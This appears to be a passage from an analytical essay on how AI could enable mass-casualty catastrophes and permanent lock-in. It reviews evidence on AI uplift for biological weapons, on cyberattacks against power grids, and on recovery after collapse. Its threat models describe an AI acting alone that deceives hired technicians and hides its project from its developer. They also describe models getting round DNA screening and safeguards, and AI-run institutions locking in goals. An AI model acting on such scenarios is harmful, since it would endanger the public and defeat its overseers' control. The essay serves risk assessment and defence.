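The effects can be opposite. In postwar Japan, voters in heavily bombed places tended to support pacifist politicians, while those in places that had lost many soldiers tended to support pro-military ones. It would therefore be hard to predict the political effects of an AI disaster from the number of deaths alone. All these effects are also average differences between places. They show that a disaster can influence people's choices for generations, but not that it can fix those choices permanently.

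The world wars and the 1918 flu also support the idea that crises come in clusters. The First World War killed 1 to 4% of the world's population. It probably helped spread the 1918 flu, which killed 3 to 5%, and it contributed to the Second World War, which killed another 2 to 4%. Humanity recovered from all three, but the other side could have won the second war.

### Surviving a collapse

Luisa Rodriguez examined much larger disasters in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*. She defined collapse as nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, power, transport and government, failing together for more than six months. She asked whether humanity would then die out within about a generation.

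| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 4 billion | none | exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | ruined infrastructure and a severe change in climate | very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | ruined infrastructure and a temporary change in climate | fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez argues that the food and other goods left behind could support the survivors for a year or more while they learned to farm and fish. Her argument also relies on the survivors being scattered. Suppose 8 million survivors formed 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates were independent, the chance that all of them would die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With eight groups of a million and the same 99% chance for each, it would be 92%, but Rodriguez doesn't find it plausible that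 a group that large would be so likely to die out.

Independence is a reasonable assumption for local droughts and storms. It would fail if a hostile AI were still operating and could find the groups one by one, because they would all face the same threat. Her estimates therefore fit a disaster in which people used AI as a tool or the AI stopped working along with everything else.

The philosopher William MacAskill is also fairly optimistic about recovery in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He thinks people would probably rebuild an industrial society even after losing the great majority of the population, though he worries that it would be harder if earlier generations had burned the coal that was easy to reach. But he argues that moral progress can depend on chance. In his view, the abolition of slavery was not inevitable, so a society that regained electricity and computers might not regain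 the same values.

*Population After a Catastrophe* argues, more pessimistically, that people would keep their preference for small families, so the population probably wouldn't return to its present size. The societies that avoided a terminal decline might do so through authoritarian government or strict roles for women and men, although greater concern for the future could have the same effect. Predictions about family size after a global disaster are very uncertain, but the argument shows how the population could recover through people adopting values most people today would reject.

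Rodriguez explicitly leaves out permanent dystopia, endless stagnation and a second catastrophe. These outcomes matter most here, so a person could accept all her estimates and still think a recoverable disaster was likely to lead to a permanent loss. But it is still unclear why the loss would be permanent. Past regimes have ended and bad values have changed, so something would have to stop that from happening again.

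### How AI could make an outcome permanent

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible for an institution to pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. AGI here means AI that can do the intellectual work people do.

Human institutions drift because their founders die, successors interpret the rules differently, and officials pursue their own interests. An institution run by AI could avoid each of these problems:

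1. It could store its goals digitally in many places and correct any copying errors.
2. It could preserve AI systems that understood those goals, and run fresh copies of them whenever someone disputed what the goals meant.
3. It could give its work to AI systems that do not age, and check them against the originals for signs of change.
4. It could use enough of these systems to put down rebellions and spread them widely enough to survive natural disasters.

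The institution would first need enough power to defend itself. Finnveden and his colleagues imagine most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to create it. Their claim is about what would be possible, and they don't argue that anyone will do it or that it would be a good idea.

AI could make a regime much more stable. At the 1% annual risk used earlier, a regime would probably fall within a century. If AI reduced that risk to one in a million a year, the regime would have a 99.9% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 37% chance of lasting a million years. These figures are illustrative, and it would be hard to get the annual risk that low.

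There are good reasons to doubt that anyone could lock in their aims this way. Perfect copying would preserve mistakes as well as goals. If every copy of an AI had the same hidden flaw, comparing them wouldn't reveal it, and they might all fail together. The founders would also need AI that reliably did what they wanted, or they might lock in the AI's aims instead of their own. Nobody has kept a complex computer system running unattended for even a century. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, Karnofsky called lock-in one of the weakest parts of his own case, which relied on a similar idea, and described his discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

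However, a regime needn't last a million years to cause a permanent loss if humanity loses the ability to recover while it lasts. Beckstead also describes how the future could be lost without any AI at the end, because scientific culture never returns and people use up the fossil fuels they would need to industrialise again. This seems less likely to be permanent than rule by AI, since the survivors would have thousands of years to find another way to recover.

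### The AI that causes the disaster and the AI that makes it last

If lasting control depends on AGI, much of the high minimum capability is needed after all. An AI that can help someone make a pathogen can't run a police force, an army and a government for centuries. But *AGI and Lock-in* relies on AI that can do people's work and has the machines and authority to act on its decisions. It doesn't require each system to surpass the best people in nearly every field, so it supports the weak claim more than the strong one.

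The high capability threshold also applies only to the AI that makes the outcome permanent. Suppose that in 2030 a group uses an AI model to spread a disease that kills ten million people, and a frightened government takes emergency powers. In 2040, a much more capable AI allows the government to keep those powers permanently. The first model needed only a narrow skill in biology, and the second might follow orders perfectly and harm no one without permission. Evaluators could not have identified the first model's part in the loss by testing whether it could take over the world.

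A recoverable disaster can lead to a permanent loss only if its political effects last until the more capable AI arrives. If an emergency government has a 5% chance of falling each year, it has a 60% chance of surviving for ten years but only an 8% chance of surviving for 50. The indirect route is therefore much more dangerous if AGI arrives soon after the disaster. A disaster could delay AGI by destroying chip factories and power stations, which would give people more time to recover their freedom. It could also start an arms race that made AGI arrive sooner.

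A successful response to a warning could create new dangers. After an AI disaster, governments might agree to set up a powerful international body that used AI to watch for the next one. That could prevent a takeover, but the body would also resemble the institution that Finnveden and his colleagues describe, backed by most of the world's powers and able to defend itself. The danger would depend largely on whether its founders gave people a way to change its goals or shut it down, and they might have to decide while still dealing with the disaster.

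## How much AI ability mass killing would take

AI could help someone kill many people in several ways, but researchers have mostly measured its effect on biological attacks. Such an attack takes at least four things: knowledge, materials and equipment, practical skill, and a way to release what the attacker has made. AI mainly provides knowledge, though it can also teach some of the skill by answering questions while a person works. It helps less with the other two, because someone still has to obtain a laboratory and carry out the release.

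An attacker needs all four, so making one of them easy has a limited effect. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of managing each. Their chance of managing all four is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If AI raises the chance of getting the knowledge right to 90%, the overall chance rises to 9 in 10,000, nine times as high but still tiny. The increase matters more if many people try. Over a thousand independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would rise from about 10% to about 59%. These figures are invented, and real attackers would differ greatly in what they lacked.

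| Attacker | What they already have | What AI would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| State weapons programme | All four | Nothing essential |
| Trained biologists | Most of the knowledge and skill, perhaps a laboratory | Speed, and knowledge of neighbouring fields |
| Novice | A motive and a pair of hands | Most of the knowledge, and teaching |
| AI acting alone | Much of the knowledge | Money, helpers or robots, and secrecy |

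How capable the AI would have to be therefore depends on the attacker. The Soviet programme needed no AI. But training and money don't guarantee success. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had both, and its biological attacks in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone.

### Tests against experts

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of difficult questions about problems that come up in laboratories. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker has to pick all the true ones and no others. Experts averaged about 22%, even though they could use anything except AI and their colleagues. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions from their own specialities.

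Newer models score higher. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports a score of 58%. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity research group SecureBio, reports about 61% for OpenAI's latest model, excluding questions the model refused to answer. SecureBio found mixed changes across its tests and no sudden jump in biological ability.

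The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found something similar with its own questions. AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models first reached its expert baseline in 2024 and now exceed it by up to 60%. They were also up to 90% better than experts at helping people work out why an experiment had failed.

These results show what information AI can provide, but not what a person can do with its help. Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with other resources, such as the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift on eight sets of written and computer tasks. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Ten people without a science background did the written tasks, sometimes with AI and sometimes without.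 Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, did longer tasks, each working either only with AI or only without it. The AI models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. That comparison may overstate the novices' advantage, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

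### A trial in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this help carried over to physical work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus. The virus they used was harmless. The AI group had the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The judges didn't know which group a sample came from.

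Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded, though even that difference could have been due to chance. The team pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may even have reduced the chance of success.

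The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few people in either group did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people in the AI group than in the internet group completed the step.

On the other hand, participants in the trial had an easier job than an attacker would. Hong and colleagues gave them a working laboratory and all the materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

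AISI's results are more worrying. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, and AISI tested feasibility in a real laboratory. AISI also found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This is consistent with the larger trial, in which a few novices also succeeded, and writing a workable plan is easier than carrying it out.

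### Why high scores and a small effect can both be true

A test gives the AI a clear question written by an expert, but a novice may not know what to ask or may leave out the detail that matters. Zhang and colleagues found that AI working alone often did better than novices using it, so the novices were evidently not getting all the help it could give. In the laboratory trial, people who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone do delicate work teaches more than reading about it.

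Errors also build up over a long project. If an AI's advice is right 95% of the time on each step, it will be right on all 20 steps of a project only 36% of the time. At 99%, that rises to 82%. A small gain on a test could therefore make a large difference in practice, at least if the user can't spot mistakes.

Bad advice does seem to have been part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the transcripts and notebooks from the trial for SecureBio and RAND. In one task, which began with planning on a computer, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having planned correctly. Only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that most had failed for lack of practical skill. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could work, so the success rate at the practical stage was up to 41%,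 not 21%.

Those 29 may have been unusually careful, so better advice might not have helped the others as much. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and answer badly written questions better. The trial is a good guide to what novices could do with AI in the summer of 2025, but they could probably do more now.

People disagree about how much a lack of practical skill would still hold a novice back. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish basic techniques, which a beginner can learn in weeks even without a teacher, from diagnosing unfamiliar failures, which takes years to learn. They argue that the easiest forms of misuse need only the basic techniques, so inexperience offers little protection. The trial gives some reason for doubt, since over 90% of participants failed to finish in eight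 weeks with everything provided, but a determined attacker could keep trying for much longer.

Even a large uplift would increase the danger by a smaller factor. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

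### Experts and new weapons

Experts may be more dangerous users than novices, because they start much closer to success and can tell when an AI is wrong. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases of risky biological research that Anthropic found among its users. All five involved scientists, though that doesn't mean any of them intended harm.

Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use *known* weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns *new* weapons. In April 2026, Anthropic described it as significant help towards effects "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". By September, it had become the ability to replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would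 otherwise have to recruit. As a precaution, Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached the lower threshold, but it judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the higher one.

Most of the evidence for that judgment comes from people trying to make plans with the models. In April, Anthropic asked biology PhDs to construct catastrophic scenarios with Claude Mythos Preview. None of them produced a plan without critical flaws, and neither did the AI on its own. Specialists working with it, however, consistently produced largely feasible plans. Anthropic concluded that the model was a "force-multiplier", which is alarming if the user is already very capable.

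Biology experts who used Mythos 5.1 gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Some of the model's figures were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and some turned out to be guesses. People who knew the subject tended to catch such errors, while others carried them into their later work.

AI can close more of the gap between non-specialists and specialists on some research problems. In another of Anthropic's exercises, teams using AI had 16 hours to devise a way to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the work of general biologists from that of plant specialists, and one team of general biologists beat a specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without AI.

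Newer models have improved only modestly. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's results for its November model. Graders thought that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier one, but no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably falls short of the higher threshold, but he complains that Anthropic hasn't said what score would cross it, and he doubts that this method would warn of a sudden change.

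OpenAI has found a similar weakness. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes two pandemic experts who concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra struggles to combine known ideas into new threats.

Specialised biological tools, which predict or design molecules, might make up for this. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Fattahi's (2026) summary of the report backed by over 30 countries, says that 23% of the best-performing tools have potential for misuse. The full report says that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that new models would help novices make weapons.

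To make misuse harder, some developers of biological AI tools publish only part of how they work. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test, built with SecureBio, of whether general-purpose AI can recreate these tools from public information. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored between 78% and 107% across the tasks, matching or beating the original tool in some cases. Withholding these details may soon give little protection against misuse.

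What these tools have achieved is easy to overstate, however. In 2025, researchers reported using one to generate new, working viruses that infect only bacteria. The blogger eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, compares this to training a model on many copies of a famous poem and then admiring its slightly altered version.

### An AI acting alone

An AI without a human partner would lose very little knowledge, since models on their own often outperform novices using the same models. But it would lose the partner's physical labor, so it would have to hire people, deceive them or use automated laboratories, and pay for all of it.

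An AI could hire trained technicians, who have the practical skill that novices lack, and give each a small, innocent-looking part of the work. But trained people are also more likely to recognise what they are making. The AI would have to invent a convincing purpose, answer awkward questions and keep the project hidden for months, including from its own developer. It would need much less deception if it had one willing and competent accomplice, and the case would then resemble that of a person with AI help.

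Automated laboratories might remove the need for helpers. Turner quotes OpenAI's description of a simulated test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and run several weeks of work on harmless organisms, operating the instruments and recovering from mistakes without further human guidance. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying. The simulation also assumed an advanced, well-equipped laboratory, and an AI would first have to get access to one.

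An AI acting alone would therefore need considerably more ability than one with human help, mostly in deception, planning and persistence, with little extra knowledge of biology. It wouldn't obviously have to surpass people at nearly everything. How much more ability it would need depends on how carefully laboratories check their customers. If many automated laboratories accepted anonymous orders, the difference would shrink even if AI stopped improving.

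### From thousands of deaths to millions

A weapon that doesn't spread from person to person harms only the people it reaches directly. To kill a thousand times as many people, an attacker would need to produce and release far more of it, which requires equipment and organisation that AI can't easily replace. A contagious disease spreads by itself, so the number of deaths depends less on the size of the attack than on the disease and how society responds.

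The same attack could cause a local outbreak or a pandemic, depending on how much isolation and vaccines slow its spread. Suppose an attack infects 100 people, and each infected person infects 1.5 others on average. The tenth round of infection would add about 5,800 new cases. If isolation and vaccines cut the average to 0.9, the tenth round would add only 35, and the outbreak would end after about 1,000 total cases.

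This is the main reason the minimum AI ability needed rises with the number of deaths. To kill thousands, an attacker might only need to copy something that experts already understand. To kill ten million, they would probably need a disease that existing vaccines, treatments and public health measures could not contain. That is close to Anthropic's higher threshold, where current models are weakest. A known disease might also kill millions if few people were immune and governments responded badly, so the two levels could overlap. RAND's study found that killing everyone is far harder still.

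### Screening, vaccines and surveillance

Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders and refuse dangerous ones. This makes materials harder to get, which is useful because AI does little to supply them. But AI might help people evade the screening. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria of one evasion test for only one of ten targets, and Anthropic doubts that passing would mean much in a real laboratory. GPT-6.2 Astra did better on a different test, in which SecureBio used a version without safeguards.

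AI companies' own safeguards therefore help to protect the screening. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with one layer of protection switched off, refused only 2% of requests for help evading it. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. Versions with the full protections always refused these requests. Safeguards don't stop someone who has their own copy of a capable model and can remove the safeguards from it.

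Surveillance and vaccines can limit deaths after a pathogen is released. If cases double every four days, detecting an outbreak two weeks earlier means there are about one eleventh as many cases to contain. Vaccines given before an attack can also raise the minimum AI ability needed for mass killing, especially if they protect against a whole family of viruses, because an attacker then can't evade them by making a small change to the virus. Cara (2026), in *Researchers Are Using AI to Create Vaccines—and It's Working*, reports that an AI-designed vaccine against many coronaviruses has passed its first human trial. It appeared safe and produced an immune response to several of them, though this kind of trial can't show that it prevents illness.

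AI will probably speed up the design of vaccines more than their testing, manufacture and delivery. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but regulators didn't authorise it until about 11 months later, in December 2020. A fast-spreading disease could kill millions in that time.

Many weak defences can together stop most attacks. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a proposal for nine layers of defence. If each layer stopped only 30% of attacks and they failed independently, about 4% of attacks would get through. Real layers would often fail together, because an attacker skilled enough to get past one is more likely to get past the next.

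According to the same analysis, cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly won't stop a state, so other countries have to deter it instead. Deterrence works because a government has a population and territory to lose. A small group with the abilities of a state programme might not care about retaliation, and governments might not know whom to retaliate against. AI that could replace world-leading specialists would therefore weaken both defences, because it would give people who can't be deterred the skills to get around limits on information and materials.

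## How much AI ability crippling infrastructure would take

An AI could attack infrastructure entirely through computers. It would not need the laboratory, materials or hands required to make a biological weapon, so working without a human partner would be less of a disadvantage. After breaking into an electricity company's systems, its main difficulty would be cutting off the power and keeping it off long enough to cripple a country, which would take more than an evening.

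| Stage | What the attacker achieves | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a network | Control of some of a company's computers | Finding a weakness and using it |
| Disrupting a service | The lights go out or the water stops | Also access to industrial equipment, and knowledge of how it works |
| Keeping a country's essential systems down | Many services stay off for weeks | Also many targets at once, and new damage as fast as engineers repair the old |

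The industrial computers that open circuit breakers and run pumps work differently from office computers and often vary from one site to the next.

Hitting many targets is much harder than hitting one. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of shutting down each of 20 regional electricity companies, and the attempts are independent. The attacker will almost certainly shut down at least one, but has only about a one-in-a-million chance of shutting down all 20.

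Repairs make it harder to keep infrastructure out of action. If an attacker disables *a* sites a day and each takes *r* days to repair, about *a* × *r* sites will be out of action at any time. If the attacker disables ten sites a day, about five will be out when repairs take half a day, and about 600 when they take 60 days. An attacker who only disrupts software has to keep finding new ways in as engineers close the old ones. Physical damage takes longer to repair, but grids have protective devices that switch equipment off before it breaks.

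### Tests on simulated networks

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

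That network had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The work took five months, as Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The models received only a goal, which was to gain administrative control of the computers in the company's research division. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December:

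| OpenAI model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer. The two Astra models, which OpenAI rates "Critical" for cyber ability, formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. After twelve successes in a row, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is probably above 78%, since a model with that rate would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time.

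*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several limits of the test. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so ordinary users could not expect the same help. Automatic protection software was running, but no person or AI responded to the attack. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the computers' security fixes dated from before September 2026. A setup error also let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the machines on its edge.

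The lack of defenders is probably the most serious of these limits. Over 15 hours, a competent security team would have many chances to notice an intruder and disconnect it. On the other hand, Zero Energy was small and tidy, while many real companies have machines they have forgotten about, which make an intruder's work easier. AISI also thinks a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

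At $168 per attempt, attackers can afford to fail many times. Even if only one in 100 attempts succeeded against real companies, each success would cost $16,800, which many criminal groups could pay.

### What the tests show about power grids

Zero Energy simulates a company that does commercial research, so beating it resembles breaking into the offices of an electricity company. Such a break-in is sometimes enough to stop a service. In May 2021, criminals locked office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution and restarted it about five days later. But an attacker who wants to control the equipment directly has to get beyond the office computers.

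AISI has another range, Cooling Tower, that includes industrial controls. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck on the ordinary computers, so the result showed little about its skill with industrial controls. The later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

The need for specialist knowledge has long protected industrial sites, because learning an obscure system took more effort than most hackers would make (Alspach, 2026, *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*). AI weakens this protection. Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber security services, tested AI models on unfamiliar industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a foothold on the edge of the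 network, they reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes, and they moved physical equipment. In another test, Claude could help plan attacks on controllers that water utilities use (Jones, 2026, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*).

Other tests show more weaknesses. The security company Irregular challenges models to find unreported flaws in real software and hardware. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, about two to four times the rates of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that leading systems gave different results from one run to the next, fell for decoys and left warning signs when defenders put them under pressure. It predates the Astra models, which were far more consistent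 on Zero Energy, though nobody was trying to catch them there.

Leading models without safeguards could therefore probably disrupt a badly defended plant. A well-run electricity company is a much harder target, because its operators watch the equipment and can control it by hand. None of these tests required a model to disable many sites at once or to keep them down while people tried to repair them.

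### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

Attackers already use AI against infrastructure. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reported a wave of attacks on utilities in August. TechRadar's *Hackers are using "evolved" capabilities in AI-generated malware* described attacks on American energy, water and farming businesses that month.

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Many of the attackers used software that security testers had designed to find weaknesses in their clients' networks. They combined it with cheap models that anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to better ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses were new. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more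 persistent than human ones, but also easy to detect. Good security practice could have prevented nearly all of them.

The FBI followed on 5 December with a warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which reports campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world. An executive order directs US agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Skinner notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), so the title doesn't mean that the tools are superhuman. Skinner adds that the US cyber security agency, CISA, has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them at infrastructure organisations.

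The FBI describes AI that automates the steps from finding a way in to stealing data, which are part of the first stage, entering a network. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), and the bureau has not said how many incidents there have been. So far, AI seems to have made ordinary break-ins more common without giving most attackers the skill to black out a region. Spies and criminals may also not much want to, since a blackout could expose a spy's access or leave an extortionist's victim unable to pay.

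AI evidently doesn't need exceptional ability, or an attacker directing it, to get into a badly protected network. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real-world systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means.

### How long past outages lasted

Past disruptions show how quickly people restore services. This table includes three cyberattacks and three outages with other causes:

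| Event | Who lost service | Time to restore it | Deaths linked to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack in western Ukraine, 2015 | about 225,000 electricity customers | up to 6 hours | none known |
| Cyberattack in Kyiv, 2016 | about a fifth of the city's electricity use | just over an hour | none known |
| NotPetya, 2017 | organisations in over 60 countries (nobody has a reliable count of people) | days to weeks | none known |
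| Hurricane Maria, Puerto Rico, 2017 | 3.3 million people | up to 11 months | about 3,000 |
| Winter storm in Texas, 2021 | about 20 million people | 42 hours on average | 246 |
| Blackout in Spain and Portugal, 2025 | over 50 million people | up to about 16 hours | about 8 |

The hackers who caused a blackout in Ukraine in 2015 had probably spent at least six months inside the power companies' networks. Engineers restored power within hours by driving to the substations and switching it back on by hand. But the attack also damaged the companies' own systems, and their control centres were still not fully working two months later.

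The Kyiv attackers may have wanted a much longer outage. The industrial security company Dragos concluded in 2019 that they had probably tried to cause physical damage and failed, partly because of mistakes in their software. A capable AI might have caught those mistakes, so the short blackout is only weak evidence of what a better attacker could do.

Russian military hackers aimed NotPetya, a piece of destructive software, at Ukraine, but it spread around the world and caused about $10 billion of damage. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers, which took ten days. Maersk was also lucky that a single copy of some essential data survived, on a computer in its Ghana office that a power cut had disconnected before NotPetya could reach it.

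The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal happened because voltage rose too high and power plants disconnected to protect themselves. Within seconds, the failure had spread across almost the whole peninsula. This was not a cyberattack, but it suggests that an attacker might not need to shut down all 20 companies in the earlier example, because a failure can spread through a connected grid. A long blackout may be much harder to cause than a wide one, though. In this case, the equipment was mostly undamaged, and France and Morocco supplied power to help restart the grid.

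Russia's attacks on Ukraine show how hard it is to keep a grid down. On 23 November 2022, missile strikes disconnected all of Ukraine's nuclear power plants from the grid, but all of them had reconnected within two days. Ukrainians endured long power cuts in later winters, but engineers kept restoring supply while Russia blew up equipment. An AI that could use only computers would have to do lasting damage without explosives, against engineers who could disconnect the controls it was using.

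To cripple infrastructure, an AI would need much more ability than current tests measure. It would have to understand many different industrial systems, coordinate attacks on them and find new weaknesses faster than people fixed the old ones. Many copies of the AI could share this work, and none of it requires AI that is better than people at nearly everything. An AI acting for its own purposes would also have to avoid cutting off the power its computers need.

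### Why length matters more than reach

Most essential services have reserves. Hospitals have generators and some fuel, water companies have water in tanks, and households have food. A short outage mainly harms people without reserves, such as those who depend on medical equipment at home. If everyone else could manage for three days, a three-day outage wouldn't harm them, no matter how many people it reached, but a fourth day would begin to harm them all. Services also fail one after another, because pumps need power, generators need fuel deliveries, and drivers need phones and working petrol stations.

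The 2021 blackout in Texas and the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal fit this pattern. A University of Houston survey found that 69% of Texans lost power, for an average of 42 hours, or about 35 million person-days without power. If people in Spain and Portugal went without power for ten hours on average, their total was about 23 million person-days. The Texas total was about one and a half times as large, but Texas had about 30 times as many deaths. Cold weather explains much of the difference, since many of the victims in Texas froze, but cold is also more dangerous the longer the heating is off.

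Fewer than a tenth as many people lost power in Puerto Rico as in Spain and Portugal, but hundreds of times as many died. The hurricane also blocked roads and damaged hospitals, so the power cut can't have caused all the deaths. The deaths amounted to about 0.09% of the population over six months. The same rate in the United States would mean about 300,000 deaths, a huge disaster but far below ten million.

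However, the rest of the United States sent Puerto Rico food, fuel and engineers. If every region lost power at once, nobody could send much help, so the outage would probably last longer and the death rate would probably be higher. This is the main reason the geographic reach of an attack matters. To kill ten million people by disabling infrastructure, an attack would have to keep repairs from succeeding across a very large area for a long time, which is probably much harder than causing a brief national blackout.

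### Whether AI helps defenders enough

Defenders can use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. British officials began testing leading models on government networks in a four-week pilot called Project DROMOS, then expanded it after it proved useful. The project found hundreds of potential problems, some critical (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*). AISI also used models to test its own systems, and within two weeks found a fault that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

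Suppose a network has 100 weaknesses, any one of which is enough to get in, and an attacker's AI has an independent 10% chance of finding each. The attacker will almost certainly succeed. If defenders fix 95 of the weaknesses first, the attacker's chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Defenders would still need ways to notice an intruder and limit the damage.

The NCSC believes the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own the network and can watch it, change it and decide what counts as normal behaviour. It adds that they will have to invest to benefit. The government has set aside £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses across the economy, and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents.

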